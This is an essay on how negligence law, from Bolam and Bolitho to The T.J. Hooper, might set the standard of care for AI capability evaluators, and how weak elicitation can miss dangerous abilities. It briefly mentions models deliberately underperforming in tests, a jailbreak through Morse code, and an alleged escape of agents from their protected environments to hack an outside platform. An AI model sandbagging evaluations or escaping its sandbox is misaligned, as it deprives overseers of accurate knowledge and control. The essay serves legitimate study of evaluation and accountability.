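# Negligence standards of care for AI capability evaluators

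## What an AI capability evaluator does and what negligence law asks

An AI capability evaluator tests what a model can do and reports the results. The evaluator may be a person or an organization, and is usually outside the company that built the model. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Much of it tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Developers and governments use the results to help decide whether a model is fit for release and what safeguards it needs.

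Negligence law, a branch of tort law, makes people pay compensation when their failure to take proper care harms someone. The standard of care is the level of care the law requires, and judges and scholars disagree about how to set it for skilled work. Under one view, the standard is what responsible members of the profession accept as proper. Under another, common practice is evidence that a court may override. A third view weighs the burden of a precaution against the risk it would have removed. All three are hard to apply to capability testing because a test that finds nothing may have been too weak to detect a capability the system has.

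### Who does the testing

Developers' own teams usually test a model first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent scrutiny of AI companies, identifies two weaknesses in this. Developers cannot foresee every outside risk of the systems they build, and the firm that judges whether a model is safe enough also wants to sell it, which pressures safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early.

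Outside evaluators include METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models; Apollo Research, a safety lab; and Irregular, a private firm that runs hacking tests. Governments also have evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested frontier models since November 2023 in areas relevant to national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit both government bodies with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

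Developers largely set the limits on outside evaluators' work. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access to a model as the public and usually worked under confidential, one-off contracts. Developers could influence the timing and scope of tests that used non-public information, and whether the results were published. Some evaluators have since gained much closer access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. The update also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing groups are too closely tied to the leading companies, though METR has said that it takes no money from frontier labs.

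These bodies look for a fairly settled set of abilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists knowledge useful for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attacks; psychological manipulation; AI research and development; and autonomy, meaning the ability to act without human direction. A capability evaluator may also report on propensity, which is whether a model tends to use an ability it has, but a finding that a model *can* do something dangerous does not depend on propensity.

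### Evaluators and compliance auditors

Questions of care require a distinction between evaluators and auditors, although people often use the terms interchangeably. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which gives assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. A compliance auditor therefore starts from a text, such as a statute or the developer's own safety policy, and checks conduct against it. The text may be vague, but it sets an endpoint for the auditor's work. A capability evaluator investigates the open question of what an AI system can do, and usually has no document that settles when to stop looking.

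Evaluating and auditing are different jobs, but one organization can do both. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol alongside reviews of companies' own risk assessments, which are closer to auditing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A court would have to determine which job the defendant was doing in the disputed case, and the same distinction will determine how far, if at all, the audit laws of 2026 apply to an evaluator.

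### How elicitation works

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. A model that gets one plain question and gives one answer often does far worse than the same model with good prompts and tools. AISI, which calls elicitation "part science, part craft", describes the usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The evaluator can write prompts that push the model to plan or to split a task into parts, give it tools such as a command line or internet access, and collect many answers and keep the best. The evaluator can also place the model inside an agent scaffold, which is software that lets the model act, read the result and try again. Other techniques are to set several copies of the model to criticise each other's work, or to train the model further on similar tasks.

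The work can run as a loop. The evaluator gives the model practice tasks, reads the records of its failures, and judges whether each one came from a lack of skill or a trivial problem. For example, the scaffold may have cut off half the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds or given up with most of its budget unused. The evaluator fixes these problems and reruns the tasks until the remaining failures seem to reflect real limits. The evaluator then runs the tasks whose results count.

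Somebody has to decide when to stop testing, and most arguments about care will be about that decision. A sensible stopping point depends on how hard a real attacker would try, which evaluators and developers do not always work out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates developers' safety policies, gave one developer half marks on this point. The developer's policy promised prompt engineering, further training and agent tools to avoid underestimating its models, but did not link that effort to what attackers would be likely to attempt.

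### The network test

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator contracts to determine whether a model can break into a defended company network unaided. It has two weeks, one set of agent tools, five attempts per task and no further training of the model. Every attempt fails, and the evaluator reports that it found no evidence of the capability. A second round, with better tools and ten times as many attempts, would have cost $200,000, but nobody runs it. In negligence law, that second round is the untaken precaution, the specific step that a claimant says the defendant should have taken.

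The case is close to real testing. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thought would take human experts 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, with no one watching for intruders, and AISI could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended one. By December, AISI had built a harder simulation with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke in on every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's total at 12 out of 12 runs. The older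 GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

### What "we found nothing" can mean

Given the evaluator's report in the network test, the model may be unable to break in, or it may have the ability and the test did not show it. The second case is a false negative.

The simplest way for an evaluator to miss a capability is bad luck. This matters because an intruder who can keep trying needs only one success. If a model succeeds on a task with probability *r* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails five times running is (1 − *r*)⁵. If *r* is 30 per cent, the rate at which Mythos Preview completed AISI's first network, this chance is about 17 per cent, so roughly one evaluator in six would see no successes. If *r* is 10 per cent, the chance of five straight failures is 59 per cent, while the chance of fifty is about half of one per cent. Five failures out of five are compatible,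 at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 45 per cent. Fifty out of fifty would lower that ceiling to about 6 per cent.

A scaffold that loses track of a long attack, however, may keep the success rate at zero no matter how often the evaluator repeats the run. AISI met a similar problem when Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, built around industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the office-computing part, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. The model's results on the ranges were also still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computing effort. A model may also perform badly on purpose, which Brundage and colleagues expect to become more likely as systems become more capable.

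The value of a null result depends on the detection probability *d*, the chance that the test reveals the capability if the model has it. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability, and assume that the test never gives a false positive. After a null result, the probability becomes *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). If *p* is 50 per cent, a null result lowers the probability to about 9 per cent when *d* is 90 per cent, but only to about 44 per cent when *d* is 20 per cent. The evaluator could write "no evidence of the capability" in both reports. This is why a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is "really just a claim about a testing configuration", as *Frontier Lag* (2026) puts it. That paper, a study of how academic work reports AI abilities, also describes what Apollo Research named the "evals gap", in which models that fail without tools or a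 scaffold often succeed once they have them.

A null result deserves more trust when other models have succeeded at the same task. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on a network that two other models had beaten every time, which makes it more likely that the failure was due to Sol itself. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a null result that is harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges in one suite and Sol solved 17 per cent, but neither solved any of the "Elite" ones. The equipment worked at the lower levels, but it is harder to tell whether it was good enough for the top level, because no model succeeded there.

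### Missing ground truth

In many trades, later events reveal a careless inspection. A surveyor who passes a rotten beam will probably learn of the mistake when the floor gives way. When an evaluator reports that a model cannot do something, it is much harder to get ground truth, meaning facts against which someone could later check the result.

A lack of reported errors is weak evidence that the evaluator was right, because the network test could miss a real capability without anyone finding out. Malicious users may never try to use the capability, or the developer's safeguards may block those who do. An attack may succeed without the victim learning that a model carried it out. The developer may also replace the model within months, and then nobody has much reason to spend $200,000 testing the old one.

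A break-in would not settle whether the evaluation was right either. The intruders may have been skilled people who used the model as an assistant, so the attack would not show that the model could do the job unaided. They may also have retrained it or used tools that did not exist at the time of the test. Occasionally a later discovery does clearly show that a test missed something. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of a system that consistently supplied bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which researchers found only after its release. Such errors come to light when somebody happens to find the ability, but no comparable event confirms that a model lacks one, and the same document acknowledges that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

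### The elements of negligence

A claimant in negligence must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, sets these out for American law, where the claimant must show that each is more likely than not. English law uses the same four elements.

Duty is an obligation to take care towards the person who was hurt. The law is unsettled on whether an evaluator owes a duty to strangers who never hired it and may never have read its report. Breach means falling below the standard of care. In the network test, the claimant would argue that a careful evaluator would have run the second round, or at least refused to report without it. The claimant might also attack the report's wording if it left out the five attempts and the single set of tools, because the reader then could not judge how weak the test was.

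Causation has two parts. The first is the counterfactual question of whether the harm would have happened if the defendant had taken proper care. For the network test, answering it requires guessing whether the second round would have revealed the capability, whether the developer would then have withheld or restricted the model, and whether the intruders would have managed just as well with another model. The lack of ground truth matters most for the first guess, because the only direct evidence would have come from running the second round. The second part, proximate cause, excludes harm that is too remote or unforeseeable. A criminal who steps in between the test and the harm may break the causal connection, though Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated the hijacking of a system as foreseeable.

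The network test so far involves no damage, and risky conduct alone gives nobody a claim. The case needs a victim, such as a company whose network intruders enter with the model's help. Courts readily compensate for bodily injury and property damage, but they often refuse claims for purely financial loss, which is much of what a break-in causes. Choi notes exceptions for professional malpractice and for some data breaches, so the outcome could depend largely on whether a court regards evaluators as professionals.

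Courts judge care by what the defendant could have known at the time. The English Court of Appeal applied this principle in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), after two men were paralysed by spinal anaesthetics in 1947. Disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules through invisible cracks. The hospital was not liable, because the profession did not then know of the danger. Choi similarly argues that reasonable care requires people who build AI models to know commonly used techniques, but not cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice. By the same reasoning, a scaffold first published six months after the network test cannot count against the evaluators who ran it.

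But the principle protects the evaluator less than it might seem to. Although the evaluator could not have known whether the model was able to break in, it could have known that five attempts with one set of tools might well miss the ability. The chance that repeated attempts all fail is easy to calculate for any assumed success rate, and AISI said publicly in April 2026 that it expected Mythos Preview to do better with more computing effort than its own test had allowed. The network test should therefore be judged by how likely a miss looked when the evaluator signed the report.

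No court appears to have answered a question of this kind. News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no ruling on an AI evaluator's testing and no lawsuit against an evaluator, though the press may have missed a case. The nearest litigation is against developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other groups joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies as defendants in a California court. The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their protected environments in July 2026 and hacked an outside platform. They seek an injunction under an unfair competition statute, not damages for negligence, so the court may never need to decide how much testing is enough.

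## First view: accepted professional practice decides, unless it is illogical (Bolam and Bolitho)

No court has yet ruled on an AI evaluator's testing, so an English judge would probably start from the Bolam test, which applies to doctors, solicitors and other skilled people. Under this test, a professional is not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of peers accepts as proper, even if other peers would have acted differently. The House of Lords later added, in Bolitho, that the peers' opinion must withstand logical analysis. Whether five attempts were enough in the network test would then depend mostly on what other evaluators think, and the judge would check only their reasoning.

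### The Bolam case

In 1954 John Bolam, a car salesman who had suffered from depression for more than a decade, went into Friern Hospital in London, where a psychiatrist recommended electroconvulsive therapy, which induces a seizure to try to relieve severe mental illness. MDDUS's *A responsible body of medical men* (2021), a history of the case from a medical defence organisation, describes the second session. Bolam lay with his chin supported and a gag in his mouth. A nurse stood on each side in case he fell, but nobody held him down, and the doctor gave him no muscle relaxant. The seizure drove the head of each thigh bone through its socket, fracturing his pelvis on both sides.

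Bolam sued the hospital's management. He argued that the doctor should have given him a relaxant or restrained him, and should have warned him of the small but well-known risk of fractures. Six other patients at the hospital had suffered fractures before him.

The expert witnesses disagreed about every precaution that Bolam wanted, and each precaution had competent opponents with reasons for their view. A distinguished psychiatrist called the lack of manual restraint "foolhardy" and testified that he always warned his patients. Other psychiatrists thought relaxants dangerous and possibly fatal, and one feared that a full account of the risks might drive a patient away from treatment. MDDUS's *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus* also describes a common belief that restraint could sometimes make a fracture more likely.

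In Bolam (1957), Mr Justice McNair told the jury to judge the doctor by the standard of the ordinary skilled person who professes to have the skill in question. He added that a doctor is not negligent if he has done what "a responsible body of medical men" with the relevant skill would accept as proper, even if another body of opinion disagrees. The jury found for the hospital.

McNair was restating older law. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a comment on the later Bolitho case, traces the test through more than a hundred years of decisions. According to *Doctor Does Not Always Know Best* (2007), McNair meant his standard of the ordinary skilled person to apply to all professions. isurv's case summary, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, describes it as the widely accepted test of professional negligence in every field. An AI evaluator could therefore invoke it if a court accepts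 evaluation as skilled work of the relevant kind.

### Why judges defer to a profession

The Singapore Court of Appeal gave the most forceful judicial defence of the rule in *Dr Khoo James and Another v Gunapathy d/o Muniandy and another appeal* (2002). Madam Gunapathy had surgery to remove a brain tumour, followed by radiotherapy. Later scans showed a small nodule, which the radiologist thought was probably scar tissue. Her neurosurgeon thought that some of the tumour had survived, because a scar should have faded over the intervening ten months, and a second neurosurgeon agreed that it was a tumour. She chose to have a single high dose of radiation, which killed healthy brain tissue and left her with paralysis on her right side and severe difficulty speaking.

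The trial judge found the doctors negligent, criticised some of the experts who had supported them, and awarded about S$2.56 million. The appeal judges reversed the decision. They wrote that a judge can follow medical arguments but is "quite out of his depth when called upon to adjudicate over them". They thought it would be "pure humbug" for a judge with hindsight to replace the doctor's opinion with his own.

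This argument rests on how trials work as well as on modesty. A judge hears a few experts, chosen by the parties, over a few days. Cross-examination can expose an expert who contradicts himself, but it is a poor way to settle a scientific dispute that the experts have not settled among themselves. A judge who picks a side will sometimes be wrong, and practitioners will then have to follow the mistaken ruling.

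The Singapore Court of Appeal (2017) added that even if a court could tell which of two camps was right, it would be unfair to hold a defendant liable for a view that other competent members of the profession reasonably shared. It also explained that the general standard of the ordinary skilled person is not enough, because it gives no guidance when some such people would have done one thing and some another. A defendant therefore has to show that other competent practitioners agreed with him, but not that most of them did.

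The facts of the 2017 case also resemble the problem of evaluation. After a scan suggested tumours in his pancreas, a man had surgery to remove them. He later complained that his doctors should have offered him further tests, and that they had wrongly told him a negative result would be worthless because it could not rule the tumours out. The court found no breach. An evaluator who stopped after the first round might similarly argue that a second null result would have settled little. That argument is weaker in the network test, because one successful break-in during the second round would have settled the matter.

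Practitioners also need to know in advance what the law expects of them. An evaluator can ask colleagues how many attempts they run, or read a published protocol, but cannot find out what a judge hearing a claim in five years would require. This matters more for elicitation than for much of medicine because evaluators can always try another scaffold or run ten times as many attempts. If a court could decide after harm occurred that an evaluator should have run another round, no evaluator could be confident that their budget met the standard.

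The main objection is that a profession could set its own standard too low. As MDDUS puts the criticism, under a strict reading of McNair's direction, a patient could not prove negligence if bad practice was the norm. Lord Woolf, then the senior judge in England and Wales, argued in 2001 that the courts had been too deferential to doctors. The objection is stronger where the peers all gain from a low standard, as they might in an industry that sells tests to the companies whose products it tests.

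### Bolitho and the need for a logical basis

The House of Lords responded to this worry in the case of Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old patient at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London in January 1984. He had recently had croup, and he twice had serious trouble breathing in one afternoon. A nurse called the senior paediatric registrar, Dr Janet Horn, both times, but no doctor came. Patrick seemed to recover each time. Then his breathing failed, his heart stopped, and he suffered catastrophic brain damage.

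The health authority admitted that a doctor should have attended. But only a tube in the boy's windpipe would have prevented the injury, and Dr Horn testified that she would not have inserted one even if she had come. The family's claim therefore depended partly on whether leaving him without a tube would itself have been negligent. Spencer (1998) called this second question "secondary negligence" in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*. The family's experts thought that any competent doctor would have inserted the tube, and the authority's experts disagreed.

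In *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), Lord Browne-Wilkinson gave the main speech in the House of Lords. He held that a court need not accept an opinion just because qualified people hold it. The court must be satisfied that the opinion has a logical basis. Where the matter involves weighing risks against benefits, the experts must have considered both and "reached a defensible conclusion". The authority's experts met this requirement, so the family lost. Putting a tube into a small child's windpipe is invasive and has its own risks, and Patrick had seemed well between the episodes, so a responsible doctor could have decided to wait.

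Singapore's judges later divided the check into two steps, which the country's Court of Appeal restated in 2017. The judge first considers whether the expert has taken account of everything relevant, including the risks and benefits of the alternatives. A bare assertion that the practice is acceptable does not pass this step. The judge then considers whether the conclusion is defensible, meaning that its premises do not contradict each other or the proven facts. The judges described a logical opinion as one whose reasons are sufficiently comprehensive and not obviously unsustainable.

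This is a low bar, because a judge may think an expert's conclusion is even badly mistaken and still have to accept it if the reasons were complete and consistent. The 2017 judgment also distinguishes an illogical opinion from an irrelevant one. If an expert describes the right course for a situation different from the defendant's, the opinion does not support the defendant's practice, so it fails the Bolam test before the judge considers its logic.

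### When a whole profession is wrong

Lord Browne-Wilkinson relied on two earlier cases in which judges had held defendants liable even though they had followed a widely accepted practice. One was *Edward Wong Finance Co Ltd v Johnson Stokes and Master*, which the Privy Council, then Hong Kong's final court of appeal, decided in 1984. Solicitors there almost always completed mortgages "Hong Kong style", in which the lender's solicitor handed over the money in return for a promise that the borrower's solicitor would send the signed documents later. In this case, the borrower's solicitor took the money and disappeared. The Privy Council held the lender's solicitors liable because the risk of this was obvious and they could have guarded against it.

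The other case, *Hucks v Cole*, was about a general practitioner whose patient had infected sores around the time she gave birth. A laboratory had identified a dangerous bacterium that penicillin would kill. The doctor had put her on a different antibiotic and did not switch to penicillin, and she developed blood poisoning. Other doctors testified that they would have done the same. In 1968 the Court of Appeal held him negligent because he had knowingly left her exposed to a grave danger that he could have removed easily and cheaply.

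In both cases the profession had little defence except that everyone did it. The lender's solicitors could have protected their client without giving up the speed of the local system, and no good medical reason for withholding penicillin emerged at the trial. Bolitho was different because the precaution might have hurt the child. A claimant who wants a judge to reject accepted practice should therefore look for a precaution that imposes little burden and does no harm.

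Judges seldom find accepted practice illogical. Lord Browne-Wilkinson expected that in the "vast majority of cases" the support of distinguished experts would itself show that an opinion was reasonable (quoted in part in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*). The Singapore Court of Appeal likewise wrote in 2017 of "rare occasions", and suggested that they arise when many members of a profession have failed to reassess their methods after knowledge advanced, or still hold outdated ideas. In such cases, the court said, doing what those colleagues do does not protect a practitioner.

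Both remarks come from medicine, where experts have long training and can usually see what happens to their patients. A judge has less reason to presume that practice is sound in a field only a few years old, whose members seldom learn whether their conclusions were right. Elicitation methods also go out of date much faster than surgical ones. An evaluation team that chose its agent tools in January could be using obsolete ones by the summer, and so could every other team. A court would therefore probably find grounds to override the profession somewhat more often with evaluators than with doctors, though no case has tested this.

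### Disclosure of risks

Courts have moved furthest from deferring to professional practice when deciding what professionals must tell people. English law used to apply the same rule to advice as to treatment. In *Sidaway* (1985), a majority of the House of Lords let medical opinion decide which risks a doctor should mention, and Lord Diplock called the doctor's duty a single whole that judges should not divide. Lord Scarman dissented, preferring the rule in the American case of *Canterbury v Spence* (1972) that a doctor must disclose the risks a reasonable patient would think significant.

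The High Court of Australia took a view similar to Lord Scarman's in *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992). Maree Whitaker, who was nearly blind in one eye, had an operation on it and lost the sight of the other. Her surgeon had not mentioned this risk, which was about one in 14,000, and there was evidence that other reputable surgeons would not have mentioned it either. The court held him liable because what a patient needs to know to decide is not a matter of medical skill. Malaysia's highest court apparently went further in 2007. *Doctor Does Not Always Know Best* interprets its decision as adopting the Australian approach for every kind of medical negligence. In 2017, the court restored the Bolam test for diagnosis and treatment.

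In the UK the change came with *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was diabetic, and her obstetrician did not tell her of a 9 or 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The boy was born with severe disabilities. The Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. *Medical Negligence and Patient Autonomy* traces the reasoning to Lady Hale's statement that negligence law protects a person's freedom to decide what happens to her body. Singapore adopted a patient-centred test for advice in 2017, but kept the Bolam and Bolitho rules for diagnosis and treatment.

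*McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) limited the exception. A cardiologist had not offered anti-inflammatory drugs to a man with inflammation around the heart, because she thought them inappropriate when he was not in pain. He died, and his family argued that she should at least have told him about the drugs. The Supreme Court rejected this argument. It held that a doctor must discuss every reasonable treatment, but that deciding which treatments are reasonable is a professional judgment, to which the Bolam test applies. In the court's example, a doctor who considers only four of ten possible treatments reasonable, with the support of a responsible body of doctors, must tell the patient about those four but need not mention the other six.

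It is uncertain how much of this carries over to evaluators, because the company that commissions a test has no bodily autonomy to protect. But other choices also depend on knowing the risks, and in *O'Hare v Coutts* (2016) an English judge declined to use the Bolam test to decide how fully a bank had to explain investment risks to its clients. If courts treat an evaluation report as advice, the reader's needs could determine how much it should disclose about the weakness of the test, whatever evaluators normally write. On the same analogy, other evaluators would still determine which further tests were reasonable options. If they considered the $200,000 second round a reasonable option, the evaluator would have had to tell the client about it.

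### The American change of course

American law traditionally protected doctors more than English law did. A patient had to prove that the doctor had departed from medical custom, and a jury could not find that the custom itself was careless. Defendants in most other occupations never had this protection.

In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose "restatements" of the law often influence courts, approved a new standard for medical malpractice. It defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers would regard as competent. According to epocrates' *Malpractice a new legal standard for medical negligence*, a summary for clinicians, the standard still includes prevailing practice, but juries may override customary practices that fall short of modern standards. It also gives evidence-based guidelines a larger role, although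 what to do about poor guidelines is unresolved.

A restatement does not bind any court, and each state will decide whether to adopt this one. Still, it weakens the argument that an American court should let evaluators set their own standard because doctors do. But its emphasis on competence gives evaluators some protection, because a doctor with below-median skill can still be competent under the new standard. By the same reasoning, an evaluator whose scaffold was worse than AISI's would not be negligent for that reason alone.

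### The UK Taskforce and Choi on AI work

England now has some guidance on how these rules apply to AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a Legal Statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Overall, it concludes that existing law can deal with harm from AI without a new liability regime. The Statement does not bind judges, but English judges have adopted earlier ones on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* notes.

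The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Statement stays close to Bolam on professional standards. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a court should consider whether the defendant acted as a reasonable body of the profession would have, and the answer will change with technology and common practice. The court will need expert evidence on what a reasonable professional would have done in the task at hand, and will take account of any regulatory guidelines. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's view that reasonable care is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific".

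The main examples are professionals who use AI as a tool. They should understand it, supervise its output, and make sure there has been "sufficient testing" for the intended task. Professionals may also be negligent for not using AI. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) gives the Taskforce's examples, including a radiologist who does not use a highly effective, reasonably priced system for finding tumours, and an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud in a huge set of transactions. Clyde & Co connect the radiologist example to Bolitho because the refusal to use the system might not withstand logical analysis.

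Unlike a radiologist, an evaluator examines the AI system itself, but both cases raise the question of when a careful professional must adopt a better method. Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that statistical superiority alone should not create a duty to adopt a medical AI system. Institutions must also have endorsed it, and doctors must have enough information about it to make an informed judgment. If courts applied the same reasoning to elicitation, evaluators would not have to use a better-performing scaffold as soon as it was published, but they might well have to once AISI or a comparable body had recommended it and explained how to use it.

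An evaluator's findings may also affect whether the developer is liable. The Taskforce thinks a developer could, in rare cases, be liable for creating a "source of danger" if it builds a model without suitable safeguards, knowing that misuse could cause certain kinds of harm. A developer that has received a null result may be able to deny knowing this, which would give the injured person more reason to sue the evaluator.

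In the United States, Bryan Choi has considered whether courts should judge AI developers as professionals. According to a review of his work in Jotwell, an online law journal, a jury applying the ordinary standard decides whether the developer acted reasonably, while under a professional standard the profession determines what care is required. For the near term, Choi prefers strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, because AI is not yet an accepted part of ordinary life. He expects courts to move away from strict liability as that changes. He thinks they should then use the professional standard for work that requires discretionary judgment and on which experts do not agree, and ordinary reasonable care where experts can agree on a baseline.

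Choi writes about the people who build AI systems, but his division suits evaluators quite well. Whether to spend a limited budget on more attempts, better tools or further training is a matter of judgment. Checking that the scaffold passes the whole task to the model is a baseline on which every competent evaluator would presumably agree. Choi's approach is in some tension with Bolam, because he treats a lack of consensus as a reason to adopt the professional standard, whereas a defendant under Bolam needs at least one responsible group that accepts what he did. The two are compatible where a field has several established schools, but they diverge where a field is too new to have any, since the defendant then has no such group to rely on.

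### Whose opinion would count in the network test

To use the Bolam test, the evaluator would need witnesses skilled in its own line of work, such as staff from METR, AISI or Irregular. The claimant might call professional penetration testers, who break into networks for clients and know how long a determined attacker persists. Their evidence would be relevant to the danger, but an excellent penetration tester may not know how to get a language model to break into a network, or what the model's failures mean. A court would probably look mainly to people who test models. These might include the developers' own teams, who often know a model best but have an interest in its release.

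The responsible body need not be large. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), the English Court of Appeal accepted that a small number of specialist spinal surgeons could be one. But it must include more than the defendant, since the Singapore judges held that a defendant cannot rely on a view that nobody else holds. Whether evaluators share enough practice to form such a body is a separate question of fact. We assume for now that they do, and that several of them would have accepted a two-week test with five attempts per task.

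The claimant could still argue that peers usually follow the practice but do not accept it *as proper*, which McNair's test requires. Brundage and colleagues found that developers could influence the timing and scope of some outside tests, so short tests may be common because developers will not pay for longer ones or allow enough access. If a witness admits that she runs five attempts but considers five inadequate, her evidence would show only that the practice is common, which would not help the evaluator much.

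The witnesses must also assess the practice for the purpose at issue. Five attempts may be a sensible way to compare this year's model with last year's without being a sensible basis for a report, on which someone may rely, about whether a model can break into a defended network. An expert who defended five attempts only as a way to compare models would have given an irrelevant opinion, which would fail the Bolam test itself.

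If the witnesses do address the right question and support the evaluator, the claimant gains little by showing that others do more. For example, AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at its first network, twice as many as in the network test. Under Bolam, this proves only that there is another body of professional opinion. But the rule protects choices between practices, and it does not extend to mistakes. If the scaffold cut off half of the instructions and nobody read the records, the evaluator could hardly find a responsible body of professionals that accepts this.

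### Testing choices that would fail on logic

A court applying the Bolitho check would catch fewer faults, but it would catch them however many evaluators approved. The clearest example is a conclusion broader than the test supports. Suppose the evaluator had written that the model *cannot* break into a defended network. Five straight failures are more likely than not even if the model succeeds on 10 per cent of attempts, and an evaluator would need 29 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. An expert cannot consistently hold that a 10 per cent success rate would be dangerous and that five failures show the danger is absent, and a judge needs no expertise in AI to notice the contradiction.

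Other faults contradict the proven facts. An evaluator might count an attempt as a failure of skill when the record shows that the model refused the task. It might assume that an attacker would stop after five tries, although the evaluation was meant to cover attackers who can continue for weeks. It might treat one set of tools as the best available when its own practice runs had shown that another set worked better. Expert opinion supporting any of these choices would rest on a premise that the evidence disproves, and it would fail even if every evaluator in the field agreed with it.

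The decision not to run the second round is much harder to attack in this way. The experts would have to show that they had considered what the round might have revealed and what it would have cost, so an opinion that only cited usual practice would fail. But they might explain that the $200,000 was better spent on testing whether the model helps with biological weapons, or that the developer was about to replace the model. Those reasons may be wrong, but they are consistent and do not contradict any known fact. The judge would have to accept them, even if he would have paid for the second round himself.

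*Edward Wong* and *Hucks v Cole* do not obviously change this, because the precautions in those cases were cheap, unlike the second round. But they do apply to the wording of the report. The evaluator reported that it had found "no evidence of the capability", which was true. With almost no effort, it could have added how limited the test was and that better tools might have produced a different result. If evaluators generally left such details out, they would be in much the same position as the Hong Kong solicitors, who ran an obvious risk that they could easily have avoided. It is hard to think of a logical reason for leaving them out, except perhaps where a detail would help attackers, and even then the evaluator could give the number of attempts.

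Under this first view, an evaluator who ran a weak test that responsible peers supported would probably escape liability if they described it candidly, but probably not if they overstated what it showed. This reasonably protects a developer or government that reads the report, since a reader who knows that the test was weak can ask for a better one. It does much less for the company whose network the intruders entered. That company had probably never seen the report, so a more honest description of five failed attempts would have helped it only if somebody else had read it and acted.

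## Second view: common practice is evidence but not the measure (T.J. Hooper)

A company suing over a network intrusion might do better in an American court. Outside medicine, American judges usually treat common practice, or custom, only as evidence of what careful people do, whereas under the Bolam test it often settles the question. An evaluator who tested a model the way every other evaluator does would have that in its favour, but a jury could still find that they all tested too little. The leading case, The T.J. Hooper, concerns two tugboats without working radios.

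### The lost barges

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia for New York and New England, each towing three barges full of coal. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, a port of refuge, around midnight on 8 March in fair weather. A gale rose the next day. The last barge in each tow began to leak, and both sank on 10 March after their crews got off.

A government station at Arlington broadcast weather reports twice a day. Its morning report on 8 March forecast increasing easterly winds, and its evening report said they would become "fresh to strong". Four other tugs with similar tows sheltered behind the breakwater that day, and three of their captains testified they had heard radio reports. The *Hooper*'s radio belonged to its captain and was practically useless. The *Montrose*'s captain had a home-made set that worked badly. The *Montrose*'s captain testified that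 he would certainly have sheltered if he had heard the forecasts, and the *Hooper*'s captain said he quite likely would have.

In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.*, trial judge Coxe rejected every complaint about how the captains had read the sky and the barometer. He thought the negligence claim failed unless the tugs' owner had a duty to supply working radios, and he found that the owner had that duty. Judge Learned Hand upheld the result for the Second Circuit in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932).

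Hand accepted that only one company in the coastal trade supplied its tugs with radios, but he did not think this excused the others. Reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, he wrote, but common prudence is never the measure of it, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts ultimately decide what is required, and some precautions are so important that omitting them is inexcusable even if everyone does it. A radio was cheap and, if maintained, reliable. It gave the crew of a slow tow, strung out over half a mile, warnings they could get in no other way.

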